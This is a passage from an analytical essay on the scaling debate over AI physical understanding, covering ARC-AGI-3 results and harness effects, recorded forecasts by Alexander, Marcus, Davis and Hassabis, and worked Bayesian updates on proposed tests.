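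If people can't agree on whether a prediction came true, the prediction wasn't specific enough. The two sides need to agree in advance on what counts as evidence.

### A steep rise on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it is to interpret even a very large improvement. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

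When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation calling this a "meaningful step change".

The rise looks less sudden once we include Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% according to the foundation's July page. The ratio of points scored to points missed rose from 0.005 in March to 0.43 in late July and 1.7 in early September, roughly tripling each month in both periods. Three results from two companies don't establish a trend, but they fit fast, steady progress about as well as they fit a single leap. The test is also too new for the AI Impacts method, because nobody can say how many years of earlier progress the rise represents.

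The highest reported scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, so keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than reasoning for longer.

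The harness explains the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but not the rise to 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8% on the Standard harness. (Many reports, including one by TNW itself, compared that 7.8% with the 99.9%, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.)

The rest of the improvement must come from the model. ARC Prize reports that Astra modeled unfamiliar games by writing their mechanics as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Outsiders can't tell how Astra acquired this ability, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, which may include many similar games.

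Marcus could reasonably say that Astra succeeded by building an explicit model of each new situation, as he had long recommended. Alexander could also reasonably say that this ability appeared in the next AI model of a familiar kind, as he had expected.

The result is only weak evidence about physical understanding. The games follow exact rules and change only when the player acts, so Astra can try a move, see its effect and write down a rule. A kitchen robot can't see friction or weight, and it can't drop a plate several times to learn how plates break. Astra still struggles with precise robot movements and with Ferrara's chain reactions.

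The result is still relevant. Causal theory shows that a system often can't learn what causes what just by watching, and Astra evidently learns a lot from its own experiments when they are easy to run and their results are clear. A useful next test would be to give it a simulated kitchen with altered physics, such as sticky plates or water as thick as honey, and count how many attempts it needs to adapt.

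### Forecasts on record

Several people in the dispute have stated probabilities. Most of their forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a person can, so they cover much more than physical and causal understanding.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Confidence | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander, 2022 | Before 2030, a language model will make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning | 66% | Probably close for written questions |
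| Alexander, 2022 | AGI will need no further paradigm shift | 40% | Open |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI needs a paradigm shift | 90% | Open |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI will need to manipulate symbols | 80% | Open |
| Davis, 2019 | AI won't reach human level across the board within 50 years | Would be surprised if it did | Open |
| Hassabis, 2026 | One or two big ideas are still missing | About 50% | Open |

Alexander suggested that a model might meet his 66% forecast by beating a ten-year-old on the kind of question Marcus had been asking. Those questions were short written prompts, and GPT-4 had answered all the old ones correctly by 2023. A fair test would have to put newly written questions to both current models and ten-year-olds. If the questions included pictures or videos, the models would be much less certain to win.

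His 40% forecast will be hard to settle because people disagree about what counts as a paradigm shift. He allowed for additions such as sensors, robot arms and the ability to take in more text at once. Since then, developers have also trained models to reason before they answer and let them use other software. People could call those changes either a new paradigm or an improvement to the old one.

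The two men were closer than their argument suggested. Alexander's 40% implies odds of 1.5 to 1 that a paradigm shift is needed, while Marcus's odds were 9 to 1. Alexander would move to Marcus's odds after seeing evidence six times as likely if a shift is needed as if it isn't.

Marcus also said he would post a video admitting his mistake if a future "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could answer subtle questions about the characters in whole novels and films, and say when to laugh. This promise is now hard to test because developers have changed more than the size of their models, so if one passes, Marcus can reasonably say that it isn't just a bigger GPT-3. His test would also measure social understanding more than physical understanding.

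Davis set similar tests in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He said he would be impressed by a program that could answer questions about a simple story or a film, or by one that could answer all of a set of science questions written to be easy for people and hard for computers. He thought AI was heading in the wrong direction, and that even after a "major turnaround" the main problems would take decades to solve.

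Language models now routinely answer questions about simple stories, and they learned to do so through the kind of training that Davis thought was unlikely to work. That counts against his forecast, at least for text. The forecast is harder to judge for films, because GPT-5.4 answered 95% of Zhu and colleagues' ordinary questions about videos without seeing the videos. A fair version of the film test would need questions that nobody can answer from the wording alone.

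Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave even odds that an idea is still missing. He said that existing techniques might be enough "with some innovation". His estimate is striking because his company has invested heavily in both language models and world models. It puts him on Alexander's side of the debate, since he thinks a missing idea slightly less likely than Alexander did in 2022.

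The same article quotes two well-known researchers on the other side. LeCun still holds that scaling up language models won't be enough, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". Both have companies or research programmes that depend on finding something new, so their statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Claims by AI companies that scaling will be enough are also weaker evidence than they seem, because those companies have a stake in it being true.

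### Observations that would favour one view

None of these forecasts includes what we should expect to see along the way. To make the difference testable, suppose that on one view, ordinary training on more cases will eventually make robots work reliably in kitchens, while on the other, that training won't be enough and progress will stall until someone finds a more general mechanism.

The table lists five things researchers might observe within five years if they ran the right tests. The probabilities are illustrative and based on judgement rather than measurement, so readers may want to substitute their own.

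| Observation | Chance if special cases add up | Chance if a general solution is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training in one physical domain clearly improves others that it didn't cover | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A robot needs far less data for its hundredth task than for its tenth | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Repaired failures often return when testers reword the problem | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Larger models handle many more combinations that their training left out | 0.7 | 0.3 |
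| One change of design improves nearly all physical tests at once | 0.1 | 0.4 |

**Untouched domains.** Researchers could train one copy of a model on video of pouring and another on the same amount of unrelated video, then test both on cutting. They need the second copy because any extra training might help a model handle the test's format. If only the first copy gets better at cutting, it has probably learned some physics that pouring and cutting share. Tang and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on PhysBench after training a model on causal explanations.

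The container test measures how much data a model needs for each new task. A laboratory should teach one model to handle 100 kinds of container in random order and record how many demonstrations each kind takes. Using the same starting model throughout separates the effect of overlap between skills from the benefit of a better starting model. If the order weren't random, the easy containers might come last, and the laboratory might mistake their ease for learning.

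**Reworded failures.** A tester could collect problems that an older model failed and a newer one solves, then reword them without changing the physics. Rewording normally lowers scores somewhat, so she would also need to reword problems that both models solved. If the newer model's score falls from 95% to 90% on those, but from 95% to 60% on the problems the older model failed, the improvement is probably specific to the original wording.

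**Untrained combinations.** Kang and colleagues' video models failed on far fewer new combinations of objects when they trained on 60 combinations instead of six. But that experiment changed the variety of the training data. A better test of scaling would increase the model's size and the number of videos while always leaving out the same combinations. If failures on those combinations keep falling, scaling is helping the model combine what it has learned, as Alexander's view requires.

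To test whether one change of design raises every score, researchers would have to compare the old and new designs using the same data and computing power, since more of either could have the same effect. They should also check for other explanations. For instance, many models receive only a few frames of each video, so a design that takes in more frames could raise scores on every video test without improving the model's grasp of physics. The test set should therefore include written problems and still pictures.

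Even if a general solution is needed, the last observation has a probability of only 0.4, because researchers might not find one within five years. Not seeing it would therefore be weak evidence for Alexander's view. The probability of not seeing it is 0.9 on his view and 0.6 on Marcus's, so someone who started with 50% confidence in Alexander's view should move only to 60%.

### How far one observation should move us

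Suppose a forecaster starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and a laboratory then reports that its robot needed far less data for its hundredth container than for its tenth. The table gives this result a probability of 0.6 if special cases add up and 0.2 if a general solution is needed. She multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two:

1/1 × 0.6/0.2 = 3/1

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% probability that special cases add up. If the robot had still needed as much data as before, that result would have had a probability of 0.4 on the view that special cases add up and 0.8 on the other view. Her odds would have fallen to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

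People who start with different probabilities still hold different probabilities after seeing the same result. To illustrate, we can use the 2022 forecasts about paradigm shifts as starting points, with Alexander at 40% and Marcus at 10%.

| Starting probability that special cases add up | After the robot needs less data | After a second, independent result of the same strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
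| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |

Someone with Marcus's starting point could thus accept the first result, update correctly and still think that he is probably right.

The second result counts in full only if it is independent of the first. Three of the observations in the table (improvement in untouched domains, less data per task and success with untrained combinations) could all come from the same overlap between skills. A forecaster who saw all three and treated them as independent would go from 50% to about 95%. If they nearly always occur together, all three provide little more evidence than one, and she should end up much closer to 75%.

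She should also allow for neither view being right. Physical understanding might need a handful of fairly general mechanisms, such as one for tracking objects and another for liquids. Suppose she gives all three views an equal chance at the start, and thinks the robot's result would have a probability of 0.5 if the third view were right. After seeing the result, she should give 46% to the accumulation of special cases, 38% to the handful of mechanisms and 15% to the single general solution. The result would still count heavily against the single general solution, but would barely help her choose between the other two.
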